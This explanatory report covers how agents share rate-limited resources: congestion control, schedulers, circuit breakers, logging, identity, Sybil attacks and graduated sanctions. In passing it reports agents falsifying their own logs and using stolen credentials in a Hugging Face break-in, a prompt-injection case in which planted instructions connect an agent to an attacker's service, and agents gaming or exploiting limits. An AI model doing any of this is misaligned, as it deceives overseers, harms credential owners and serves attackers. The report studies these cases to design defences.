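### A client that refuses to slow down

Now suppose that client A ignores overload signals but keeps raising its rate whenever there is room. At the first overload, A stays at 70 and B drops from 30 to 15. Both then grow by 7.5, so A is at 77.5 and B at 22.5 when the next overload comes. At the one after that, A is at about 83 and B at about 17. B loses a quarter of its rate in each cycle, and A's rate approaches the full capacity. B would do better to stop cooperating too, which makes this another social dilemma.

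A client that doesn't slow down may not even benefit. Floyd reports a simulation in which four senders shared a link, and three slowed down when data went missing. The fourth did not, but its data then had to cross a much slower link, so it could reach its destination at no more than 8.4% of the shared link's capacity.

| Fourth sender's rate | Its data that arrived | Other three senders' data that arrived |
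|---|---|---|
| 8.8% | 8.4% | 87.1% |
| 26.3% | 8.4% | 64.5% |
| 52.6% | 8.4% | 38.1% |
| 105.2% | 8.4% | 3.4% |

(All figures are shares of the shared link's capacity.)

The others lost nearly everything when the fourth sender sent more, and it gained nothing by doing so. An agent does much the same harm when it floods a model with requests and gives up before the answers arrive.

*Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* argues that the network itself must identify and restrict senders that take a disproportionate share during congestion. In Floyd's simulation, an enforced fair split would have removed some of the waste, but not all of it. The fourth sender could still have used a quarter of the shared link, and about two thirds of that quarter would have carried data that never arrived.

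### HiveMind

A firm that runs all the agents on an account doesn't have to rely on each one's good behaviour. HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the model provider and relays their requests. It combines several controls:

- Admission control limits how many requests are open at once, by default 5 for Anthropic and 10 for OpenAI. Further requests wait.
- Rate tracking reads the remaining allowance from the provider's replies and pauses the agents when it is nearly gone. It also keeps its own count of requests and tokens per minute.
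- Back-pressure adjusts the number of open requests by additive increase and multiplicative decrease. The number rises by 0.5 at a time while answers arrive promptly and halves when they are slow or fail.
- Budgets give each agent a maximum number of tokens. The agent gets a warning at 85%. At 100%, the program saves its state and stops it.
- A priority queue handles urgent tasks first and, among equally urgent ones, those with the smallest estimated cost.

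HiveMind also retries failed requests itself, so the agent gets a slow response instead of an error. Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind with a simulated provider and simulated agents that stopped at their first unrecoverable error.

| Workload | Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 5 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
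| Medium group | 10 | 50 | 100% | 10% |
| Large group | 20 | 50 | 100% | 10% |
| Very large group | 50 | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Replay of the April incident | 11 | 60 | 73% | 18% |
| Stress test | 20 | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| Sudden delays | 10 | 60 | 100% | 0% |

The simulated provider also failed at random on 13% of requests in the replay and 15% in the stress test, and the team attributes the remaining failures in those two workloads to these errors. Random errors can't explain the failures in the medium group, because the provider had none there. One agent in ten failed in that group, compared with none of the 50 in the largest group, and chance probably accounts for part of the difference.

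To find out which controls mattered, the team repeated the replay with parts of the scheduler switched off. Turning off retries had by far the largest effect. Without admission control or without rate tracking, all 11 agents still finished, and without back-pressure one failed. With only admission control on, 9 of the 11 failed, which is no better than the 8 that failed with no scheduler, because limiting the number of open requests doesn't help an agent that fails at its first error.

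The smaller differences mean little. The full system lost 18% of its agents in the main test of this workload but none in the repeat, so the single failure without back-pressure could easily be chance. The team didn't test the budgets or the priority queue separately.

The comparison also overstates the scheduler's benefit, because the agents without it never retried failed requests, and real agents often do. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying separately would do so at the same time and cause a new overload. This is plausible, but the published tests include no agents that wait a random time before retrying on their own. In tests on two real model servers, all the agents finished with or without HiveMind, so those tests showed only that it adds less than 3 milliseconds per request.

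A scheduler like this only works if all the traffic passes through it. It runs on one machine, and an agent that connects directly to the provider bypasses it. It can divide one firm's allowance but can't make a competitor's agents wait.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker temporarily stops traffic to a failing service so that the service can recover. HiveMind's breaker checks the most recent requests, 20 by default. If at least half of them failed, it blocks all requests for ten seconds and responds to each with an error and a time to wait. It then lets one request through as a test. If that request succeeds, normal traffic resumes. Otherwise, the block continues.

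Such a pause can end an overload that retries would otherwise prolong. A server that completes 100 requests a second can clear a backlog of 1,000 in ten seconds if no new requests arrive.

But a breaker can cut off agents that aren't causing the problem. In the opening example, the provider refused about nine requests in ten, almost all of them from the archive job. A single breaker for the whole account would also have blocked the four agents that sent very little, and the archive job would have tripped it again after each successful test. Giving each agent its own breaker avoids this when one agent's overuse causes the failures. A shared breaker makes more sense when the service itself is down.

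Some proposals extend the idea to groups of agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends a tiered response to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking over a resource. The system would first charge fast-moving agents more or limit their rates. In a serious case, it would pause all non-essential activity until someone worked out what was wrong.

The difficulty is setting the breaker's sensitivity. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared thresholds in a simulation that scored the group's welfare and its "toxicity", a measure of harm.

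| Breaker threshold | Welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 38 | 0.33 |
| 0.35 | 109 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 144 | 0.33 |
| 0.65 | 147 | 0.33 |

The lowest threshold destroyed about three quarters of the welfare without reducing harm. A threshold of 0.35 reduced harm by only about a tenth, and it reduced welfare by a quarter. These numbers come from one simulated economy and won't carry over to a real service, but they show that a stricter breaker isn't always safer.

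### Pricing

A service can also raise its price when it is busy. A firm might pay three times the usual rate to answer a waiting customer but not to summarise old documents, so it would run the document job at night, when the price is lower. Nobody has to decide centrally which job is more urgent. A flat price per token gives the firm no reason to move the job, because a request costs the same at noon as at midnight.

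Pricing favours whoever has more money, who may not have the greater need. It also works only on agents that take cost into account. An agent told to finish quickly and given no spending limit will ignore a rising price, just as client A ignored the overload signal.

Prices can also cause crowding. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest seller. That seller raises its price in response to the demand, and the agents all move to the next one. If a service becomes cheaper at midnight, every bulk job may start then. Smaller, more gradual price changes would help, as would staggering clients' start times.

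A fixed charge on every transaction is less targeted than a price that rises only during congestion. In the simulation that tested breaker thresholds, raising a transaction tax from zero to 30% cut welfare from 136 to 72, and toxicity rose slightly. The tax did not vary with congestion, so this result is little evidence about prices that do.

### Hidden or published thresholds

Reid and colleagues recommend circuit breakers on shared resources, with responses that range from slowing agents down to pausing the whole system. They say the trigger conditions "must be opaque to participants", because agents that knew them could exploit them. An agent that knows a breaker trips when the group's use reaches 1,000 requests a minute could hold the total at 999, or trip the breaker on purpose to stop its competitors.

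Published limits let a cooperative agent plan. An agent that knows it may send 50 requests a minute can work out that 3,000 requests will take an hour, and spread them out. HiveMind's rate tracking depends on providers reporting how much allowance is left. Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* lets a program look up its limits, such as a workspace limit of 1,000 requests a minute within an organisation's limit of 4,000.

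Chiu and Jain's clients manage without knowing the capacity, but they find the limit by repeatedly running into it. That is harmless when the penalty is a brief slowdown for one client. If each discovery pauses the entire system, cooperative clients cause the damage that the breaker exists to prevent, so their example doesn't support keeping the limit secret in such a system.

The threshold may not stay secret, either. A client that can test different request rates can find a fixed threshold between 0 and 1,000 requests a minute in about ten attempts. Agents can also share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. An operator could vary the threshold at random, but this makes planning even harder for everyone else.

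How much gaming matters depends on the type of limit. If 20 clients share a capacity of 100 and each may use 5, a client that stays at exactly 5 is doing what the operator intended, so the operator has no reason to hide the number. But a breaker's trigger is only a sign of trouble, and an agent can avoid setting it off while still causing the trouble. Reid and colleagues' advice reflects this difference, since they also want principals to build agreed usage limits into their agents' permissions, which principals can't do if the limits are secret.

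Operators should therefore publish each client's quota and remaining allowance, and hide only the exact conditions that trigger an emergency pause. They should still warn clients as the system approaches a pause, and tell them how long to wait once it starts. A cooperative agent can respond to a warning without knowing exactly what triggers the pause.

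## What must logs record to show which agent did what?

Dividing a shared allowance fairly depends on knowing who used it, and a guess can easily be wrong. *I blamed the agents for my rate limit*, a developer's post on the blog PHP Boy Scout (2026), describes one such mistake. The developer had more than twenty agent sessions working on his projects at GitLab, a code-hosting service. They all used his personal token, so GitLab counted their requests as his. In October 2026, GitLab introduced new limits for free accounts, and he began getting 429 errors. He blamed the agents and started giving each agent role its own account.

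The next morning, he got another warning within minutes of sitting down, although the agents had been idle all night. He asked the agent that coordinates the others to find out why. It gathered three records:

- GitLab's count of requests against his account, which comes with its replies, sampled every ten seconds
- network connections from the server where all the agent sessions ran
- a list, updated every second for five minutes, of the programs on his Mac that were contacting GitLab

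The server had sent only the sampler's requests. The automatic build programs used separate tokens, and the count stayed flat while they ran. On the Mac, Chrome was the only other program that contacted GitLab, and it sent nothing when idle.

At about 9:45, the request count rose from 9 to 78 between two samples. Eight minutes later, a second burst raised it from 94 to 130, and GitLab returned a 429 (too many requests) error that gave the limit as 100. The developer had been opening proposed code changes in his browser, several at a time. Loading each page takes perhaps 25 to 35 requests.

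No single record was enough to identify the source of the bursts. GitLab's count showed the size and time of each one, and the local records ruled out every source except the browser. The investigation covered only that morning, so the agents may still have contributed to the previous afternoon's refusals. The developer still favours separate accounts, because with twenty sessions under one identity he couldn't tell which session had done what.

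### What a useful record holds

A plan for GitLab's own records, GitLab's *Phase 2*, would log the user, network address, subscription plan and type of request at each rate-limit check. Those details would barely distinguish twenty sessions that share one token and one server. A record that can identify the agent responsible needs the time and these ten fields:

| Field | What it helps to establish |
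|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which running copy acted, not just which model or type of agent |
| Principal | Who answers for the agent and can change its instructions |
| Delegating agent | Where the task, and perhaps a bad instruction, came from |
| Credential used | What to revoke, and who else might have used it |
| Action | Whether the agent read, changed or deleted something |
| Resource | What the action affected and which limit applied |
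| Amount consumed | How much of the allowance the agent used |
| Remaining allowance | Whether the agent had warning that it was near the limit |
| Refusal received | Whether the cause was a rate limit, a spending cap or a missing permission |
| Agent's response | Whether it waited, retried at once or tried another route |

The credential field should contain a label rather than the secret itself, because a log of working keys would create the same danger as the secrets that agents left in OpenAI's package store.

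The software around the model should write these entries, because agents can falsify their own, as some did during the Hugging Face incident. The text a model produces as it works can help explain a decision, but Reid and colleagues note that this text may not match the strategy the model follows.

Even a complete log may not show that any one agent was at fault. If ten agents each use a tenth of a daily allowance, no single step caused the shortage. For such cases, Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which people or roles are accountable. To test the records, they suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct finished jobs from them, and measuring how long this takes and how often the reviewers are right.

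### The same minute in two logs

Suppose a firm may send 100 requests a minute to a customer database. Two of its agents share a key, and the support agent reports that the database has refused it. The database's log for that minute looks like this:

| Time | Key | Requests | Allowance left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:05 | Key 1 | 4 | 96 | Accepted |
| 9:00:12 | Key 1 | 90 | 6 | Accepted |
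| 9:00:20 | Key 1 | 6 | 0 | Accepted |
| 9:00:25 | Key 1 | 1 | 0 | Refused, wait 35 seconds |
| 9:00:26 | Key 1 | 30 | 0 | Refused, wait 34 seconds |

The support agent is the obvious suspect, since it reported the problem. Nothing in the log clears it. Here is the same minute with separate identities:

| Time | Agent | Principal | Delegated by | Requests | Result | Response to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
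| 9:00:05 | Support 1 | Support team | – | 4 | Accepted | – |
| 9:00:12 | Report 2 | Sales manager | Planner 1 | 90 | Accepted | – |
| 9:00:20 | Support 1 | Support team | – | 6 | Accepted | – |
| 9:00:25 | Support 1 | Support team | – | 1 | Refused | Waited 35 seconds |
| 9:00:26 | Report 2 | Sales manager | Planner 1 | 30 | Refused | Resent all 30 after a second |

The reporting agent used 90 of the 100 requests and then ignored the instruction to wait. Planner 1 had given it the job, so the firm should check Planner 1's instructions too. The database can fill in the columns for the principal and the delegating agent only if the request includes that information, for instance in a delegated token. It can record that an agent returned before the wait was over, but not that the agent went to a different service instead.

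### Records split between organisations

When a task crosses between organisations, each holds only its own part of the record. Suppose a retailer's agent asks a delivery company's agent to track 500 parcels, and the second agent queries a postal service 20,000 times. The retailer has a record of one request, while the postal service has a record of 20,000 requests from the delivery company, none of which mention the retailer. The postal service may block the delivery company, and the retailer will then see only that tracking has stopped working.

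When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, it could see what the intruders did but not who ran them. OpenAI connected its own records with the break-in only when the same stolen credentials turned up at both companies.

Without a shared identifier, investigators must rely on clues such as network addresses. GitLab's *Rate Limiting Troubleshooting* explains how its staff can look up the address, the requested page and the name the visiting program gives. These clues can mislead. In a user's report on GitLab, the service refused build jobs from unrelated projects at the same time, apparently because they all reached it through one external address.

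Reid and colleagues propose a three-part fix. A shared identity system links every agent to a principal that the other organisations can verify. Each participant signs a record of what its own agents did, and the participants combine these records in a log that reveals any later alteration. In the parcel example, the delivery company's signed record would connect the retailer's request to the 20,000 queries.

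This works among organisations that have agreed to common rules, but nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent on the open internet. A commercial platform can issue them to its own agents, but people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes a proposed type of registry that would store agents' cryptographic identifiers, descriptions of their abilities, and audit logs. It would cover only the agents that somebody chooses to register.

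### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. It proves that someone with the key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the event the text describes happened. Reid and colleagues describe the signature as a participant's commitment to the accuracy of its record. Anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures, and so can any agent that shares it.

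Suppose the delivery company signs a record of 2,000 queries and the postal service signs one of 20,000. At least one record must be wrong, and the signatures can't be used to tell which, even though both are valid. But neither side can later deny the figure it gave. If the two figures match, the evidence is stronger, because both organisations would have had to make the same error or agree on a false number for the count to be wrong.

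Tamper-evident storage makes changes anywhere in the log detectable. In a common design, each entry includes a hash, a short code that software computes from the entry before it. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. A person who controls the log could recalculate every later hash, so the other participants need to keep their own copies of recent hashes. Neither signatures nor hashes can reveal an event that nobody recorded.

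### How many agents identify themselves

Few agents give websites a reliable way to recognise them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. For seven of them, developers published both the name the agent gives when it visits a website and the network addresses it uses. A website needs both to identify an agent reliably, because any program can copy a name.

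Six of the 30 agents used browser-like names and home or local network addresses, which makes their traffic look like a person's. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. The signature lets a website confirm that a request came from that product, but it doesn't identify which user the request was for. For 21 agents, the team found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI.

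These figures describe what developers had published, not how the agents behaved, because the team ran no experiments. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but the team received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some practices may also have changed since then.

According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, a browser agent from the AI company Perplexity, did not identify itself as an agent. Site operators also can't report a fault to an agent's developer if they can't recognise the agent.

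### One owner with many identities

Records linked by principal can also reveal a customer who uses extra accounts to get around a quota. Suppose a weather service allows each customer 1,000 free requests a day, and four accounts each send 990, just under the limit. If the records show that all four belong to one firm, the service can see that the firm has sent 3,960 requests, nearly four times its allowance.

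Having many accounts does not prove cheating, though. Reid and colleagues see some evidence of fabricated identities on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per owner. But a person may run many agents for legitimate reasons, and the researchers may have missed some owners.

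When a service doesn't know who owns an account, it has to infer the owner from clues such as payment cards, network addresses and the timing of requests. But students at one university may share an address, and agents on the same model tend to make the same choice at the same time, as in the two-server experiments, so shared addresses and similar behaviour are poor signs of common ownership.

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a service's 10,000 customers use extra identities, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It flags 90 of the guilty customers and 198 innocent ones. Fewer than a third of its alarms are correct, so the service should look for further evidence before it imposes any penalty.

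Verifying owners would reduce these errors but also weaken privacy. Reid and colleagues mention identity documents, phone numbers and credit cards as possible checks. Records linked to a verified person could show which medical pages their agents read or which jobs they applied for. An issuer could limit this by giving each service a different code for the same person. The weather service could then link the four accounts without learning the owner's name, and two services couldn't easily combine their records. But the issuer could still connect all the codes to the person, and an owner who spread the abuse over several services would be harder to catch.

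### Monitoring fast enough to stop damage

A log may be good enough to explain an overload but too slow to prevent it. The developer's sampler checked GitLab's count every ten seconds, and one burst added 69 requests between two checks. The checks used 6% of his allowance, and checking every second would have used 60%. A gateway that handles all of a firm's traffic can avoid these extra requests by reading the count in ordinary replies, and it can hold back a request before sending it.

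Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents they examined either had no usage monitoring or notified users only when they reached the rate limit.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI had such an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and let the test continue. Reid and colleagues say that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access and undo its actions. An irreversible action has to be checked before the agent takes it.

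Some overloads are visible only in the combined traffic. If 30 firms each send four requests a second to a service that can handle 100, the service receives 120 a second, but no firm's own monitoring shows anything unusual. The service can detect this overload itself. To detect a pattern that spans several services, the services would have to pool their data, and according to Reid and colleagues, the infrastructure to do that on the open internet does not yet exist.

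### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, with a level of traceability suited to their purpose (European Commission, *Article 12*). This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for many systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

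The later date covers stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028.

Once the rules apply, providers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, according to Article 19 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change that period. The law amending the act, published on EUR-Lex, lets the AI Office examine and copy records when it inspects a provider it supervises. The office supervises many companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system that uses it.

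The Act's definition of high risk depends on a system's purpose, not how much traffic it sends. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under the logging rules, while one that only overloads a code host probably would not. The incentive to keep good records of the second agent has to come from contracts, customers or voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues report that one such standard, AIUC-1, already requires logging the full chain of agents' actions.

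## How can rules be enforced among agents with different owners?

Even when a log shows that one agent used up a shared allowance, someone needs the power to act on that evidence. If the agent belongs to the firm that was harmed, a manager can switch it off. If it belongs to another firm, the manager can complain, refuse the agent's requests or go to court, but the other firm may have profited from the overuse.

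### Hardin and Ostrom

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps everything it earns, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow earns its owner 10 but reduces the value of the grass by 20. The owner bears a tenth of that loss, or 2, and so gains 8, while the group loses 10. Every herder has the same incentive, so they keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

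Hardin expected appeals to conscience to fail, because people who held back would lose out to those who didn't. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that if an organisation sets its agents to respect a shared resource, it soon falls behind competitors that take more. Hardin's remedies were private ownership, or coercion that the people affected had agreed to.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many communities had looked after pastures, forests and irrigation systems for centuries without dividing them up or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let farmers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Ostrom also studied communities that had failed, and she identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to share. Hardin later accepted that his argument applied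 only to unmanaged commons.

### Ostrom's conditions among agents

The members of a village commons know who may use it. A paid API has a similar boundary because each customer has an account, but that boundary is weak if one firm can open ten accounts. A public website usually has no such boundary.

The rules also have to suit the resource, which is easier with software than with a fishery. An operator can test how many requests its servers can handle and change the limit within minutes, while nobody knows exactly how many fish a lake can spare. However, lasting commons usually let the people bound by the rules help change them. A model provider's customers can ask for a higher limit but have no vote on how the provider sets it.

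In the Spanish irrigation systems that Ostrom studied, farmers took turns with the water, so each had a reason to check that the previous one stopped on time. A service can count requests with almost no effort, but it may be able to trace them only to a shared key, or to a company that was passing on someone else's requests.

Penalties in these communities started small because a neighbour who had made a mistake would usually comply after a reminder. A service can likewise slow a client down before suspending it, although the reminder has no lasting effect on an agent that keeps no memory between sessions.

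People who share a resource need a quick and cheap way to have their disputes heard. Farmers around Valencia take theirs to a water court that meets every week. Clients of an online service often have nothing comparable, as innocent SourceHut customers found when the service blocked whole cloud providers.

Ostrom's last two conditions are that governments let users run their own institutions, and that large systems consist of smaller groups within wider ones. Workspace limits within an organisation's overall limit already follow the second pattern. It is less certain that governments would let operators act together. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a whole shared system to stop a failure from spreading.

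Villagers also stay in one place and their neighbours know them, so a farmer who cheats will meet the same people next year. But an agent may exist for ten minutes, and its owner can start another under a different name.

### The deterrence condition

A penalty deters someone who weighs costs against benefits only if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a firm gains 10 by using extra accounts to get around a quota, and the service detects one case in five. The penalty must exceed 10 / 0.2 = 50 to make the violation unprofitable on average.

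| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 200 |
| 20% | 50 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 100% | 10 |

Better records therefore allow milder penalties. These figures assume that the firm keeps its gain even when caught. If the service can also take back the gain, the penalty at 20% detection only has to exceed 40.

Now suppose the penalty is a ban, but the firm can return under a new identity that costs 5. It will buy the identity, so the most it can expect to lose is 0.2 × 5 = 1, against a gain of 10. Neither a harsher ban nor better detection would deter the firm, because even if it were certain to be caught, it would gain 10 and lose only 5. To deter it, the service needs new identities to cost more than 50, or penalties that follow the owner from one identity to the next.

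### Cheap pseudonyms

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that a community whose members can change names at will can still sustain a good deal of cooperation if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have built up a good record. A cheat who changes names has to start again as a newcomer. Honest newcomers are treated worse too, but Friedman and Resnick proved that, in their model, no other arrangement could sustain much more cooperation.

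In the example above, an identity costs 5 to create, so each newcomer would have to pay at least 45 more in dues. If the service raised its detection rate from 20% to 50%, dues of 15 would be enough. Spending money on monitoring therefore reduces the dues that honest newcomers have to pay.

Reputation scores need the same protection. Steven Johnson's *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for agents that maintain a knowledge base together. (This is not the Johnson who studied crowding.) Part of an agent's standing is the score *α*/(*α* + *β*), where both values start at 1, *α* rises with good outcomes and *β* rises with bad ones. After two good outcomes and eight bad ones, an agent scores 3/12, or 0.25. A new identity scores 0.5, so the agent could double its score by creating one. The protocol counters this by giving newcomers the lowest voting weight and barring them from reviewing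 others' work until they have taken part often enough.

### The Sybil problem

A cheat can also use many identities at once. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur gave this tactic its name and argued that a system cannot realistically rule it out without a central authority to vouch for identities.

Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that registers identities A, B, C and D. The first three report good experiences with D, so a stranger who checks D's reputation sees what look like three satisfied customers. Multiple identities also weaken sanctions. If a firm spreads its traffic evenly over ten identities and the service bans one, the firm loses only a tenth of its capacity.

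The remedy is to tie each identity to a principal whom others can verify. A reputation system could then disregard endorsements that all come from one owner, and a ban could cover all ten identities. Penalties also have to reach the principal because, as Reid and colleagues point out, threats of dismissal or legal liability don't work on an agent. The principal has money and contracts to lose, and can change the agent's instructions.

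This remedy can penalize the wrong people. Reid and colleagues note that an attacker can take over other people's agents instead of registering its own. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in used other people's credentials, so penalizing the credentials' owners would have punished victims. Bans are also hard to enforce across services, because without a central provider in touch with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to announce that it is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but don't suit agents that run for months.

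### Experiments on punishment and reputation

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested reputation and punishment in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Groups of 12 agents, all running the same model, played a game in which one agent decides how much of its resources to give another, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each agent keeps more by giving nothing. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated others. After each generation, the more successful half survived, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies.

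Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with the highest average scores, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Letting donors spend resources to take twice as much away from a recipient raised the Claude groups' scores further but didn't help the other two models. The same rule can therefore succeed or fail depending on which model the agents run, which the owner of a public service can't choose.

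In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied punishment using a public goods game like the one in the previous experiments on selfish strategies. In each round, agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. Some conventional models kept cooperation high throughout. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated much less, often leaving others to contribute. All these models are old by late 2026, but the result is another reason not to assume that more reasoning produces more restraint.

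Both experiments let agents see who had done what. A rate-limited API with thousands of anonymous users does not, and Willis and colleagues note that reputation and tit-for-tat are harder to apply in games with many players. An agent that responds to a cheat by taking more itself hurts everyone who shares the resource.

Agents may also misjudge whom to trust. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. Reid and colleagues warn that language models give too much weight to praise when they summarise what others think of an agent, so a reputation system would have to reward honest criticism. They know of no deployed system that both does so and resists Sybil attacks.

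Groups can misuse a power to exclude, too. In Rehm's harshest fishery, removing members helped the survivors whether or not those members had overfished.

### A ladder of sanctions

Johnson adapts Ostrom's graduated sanctions to agents. An agent first gets a warning, then a lower rate limit, then suspended privileges, and finally a ban. Abuse of the system and coordinated misconduct count more heavily than poor contributions. Agents and their operators can look up the rules and their own standing, and ignorance of either is no excuse. At the higher levels of sanction, the system notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and fix it.

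An agent that doesn't remember a warning may repeat the offence immediately, so the system has to enforce each restriction itself. A lower rate limit, for example, slows the harm whether or not the agent learns anything.

If an agent's errors look random, such as duplicate submissions or badly formatted entries, the protocol treats them as a probable malfunction and quarantines the agent. It reduces the agent's voting weight and moves its contributions to a low-priority queue, but doesn't count the errors as offences. If the operator hasn't repaired the agent by a deadline, the ordinary ladder of penalties applies. Without the deadline, a cheating agent could avoid punishment indefinitely by making its misconduct look like a bug.

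A ladder also protects innocent clients from a detector's mistakes. Suppose a service checks each client once a month, and the check flags 2% of careful clients and 20% of abusers. If errors in different months are independent, a year of checks has the following results:

| Rule | Careful clients who lose access | Abusers who lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at the first flag | 22% | 93% |
| Ban at the third flag | 0.15% | 44% |

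Waiting for a third flag before imposing a ban almost eliminates wrongful bans but fails to ban more than half of the abusers. Warnings and lower rate limits after the first two flags reduce the harm abusers do in the meantime. But errors often aren't independent. For example, a shared network address may trigger the same false alarm every month and reach the third flag within three months.

Nobody has shown that Johnson's ladder of sanctions works. Johnson tested the wider protocol on 100 simulated agents of seven behavioural types, but the simulation never triggered the sanctions, and Johnson describes them as unvalidated. The protocol did judge contributions better than a simple majority vote, with a precision of 0.826 against 0.791 under moderate disruption and 0.807 against 0.740 under severe disruption. Weighting votes by reputation contributed 3.2 percentage points under moderate disruption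 and 6.9 under severe disruption.

### Tiers of access

A ladder responds to what a client has done. Tiers set its access in advance, according to who it is and what it wants. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose four levels for websites:

| Client | Access |
|---|---|
| Anonymous agent on a personal errand | Free, with a rate limit |
| Agent of a signed-in subscriber | Whatever the subscriber has paid for |
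| Crawler that collects training data | A licence on negotiated terms |
| Client that behaves maliciously | None |

The tiers are based on the principle that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents. A person may read a newspaper's free pages but may not copy a million pages for resale, so the same is true of the person's agent.

An agent would add several lines to each request, naming itself, the kind of user it represents, its purpose and the request rate it expects to need. It could also attach a token to prove that its user has a subscription. Websites that don't recognise these lines would ignore them, so agents could start sending them before every site was ready. Each publisher would choose its own rate limits.

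The weak point is that a signature can confirm which company's agent sent a request, but not why. A company that controls its own signing key can still describe a training crawl as a personal errand. Bandara and colleagues compare this to email, where verifying senders reduced some kinds of abuse but didn't end spam. They suggest also watching for behaviour that doesn't fit the declared purpose, but concede that this raises privacy concerns and needs infrastructure the web lacks.

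Anonymous free access has the Sybil problem as well. If the limit is 50 pages an hour for each anonymous agent, a firm that presents itself as 200 agents can fetch 10,000 pages an hour. The site could set a combined limit for all anonymous agents, but the firm could then use up everyone else's share.

The tiers are a proposal, and the paper's list of its contributions doesn't include a test of them.

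### Who can act in three settings

What anyone can do about a breach depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings:

| Setting | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation | Change or stop any agent |
| Agreed federation | Each member, for its own agents; the federation, for what passes between them | Set binding limits, suspend members' agents, settle disputes |
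| Open internet | Each organisation, for its own agents and services | Refuse requests, limit its own exposure, join voluntary schemes |

An organisation hardly needs deterrence to control its own agents. If its reporting agent overloads a database, an administrator can lower the agent's quota or revoke its credential the same day.

A federation is a group of organisations that accept common rules. They may agree on the rules among themselves, or a marketplace may set them for its sellers. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both countries work within an international framework. Members can name arbitrators and decide what counts as evidence before any dispute begins. The federation can also enforce some rules automatically. In one example from Reid and colleagues, a marketplace suspends sales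 agents whose prices rise together in a pattern that suggests collusion.

The federation meets more of Ostrom's conditions than the other arrangements between strangers do. Membership provides a boundary, and expelled members lose business if the marketplace is where the customers are. Expulsion would do little to deter a member that could rejoin under another name for a small fee, so the federation also has to check who is joining.

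An agent can leave the federation's protection without its owner noticing. For example, a stranger might ask it to continue a negotiation on another service, where the federation's rules and records don't apply. The security company Zenity Labs showed that planted instructions could make an agent connect to an outside chat service and receive messages from an attacker's program. A list of approved services, enforced by software outside the model, would prevent this.

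On the open internet, an organisation can still decide which strangers its agents deal with and how much those agents may risk, and it can put hard caps on their requests and spending. It can do little about other people's agents except protect its own systems, block those agents, and turn to contracts and the courts.

### Blocking by network operators

A company that carries traffic for many websites can block a client from all of them. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles more than 16% of the world's internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers unless a site permits them, according to Bandara and colleagues. It also introduced a scheme for charging crawlers. Over the next six months, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search engines' crawlers.

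Cloudflare's own figures help explain why site owners wanted this. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site. OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's fetched 73,000. These ratios are for crawlers, whereas an agent that visits a shop on a user's behalf may be ready to buy something.

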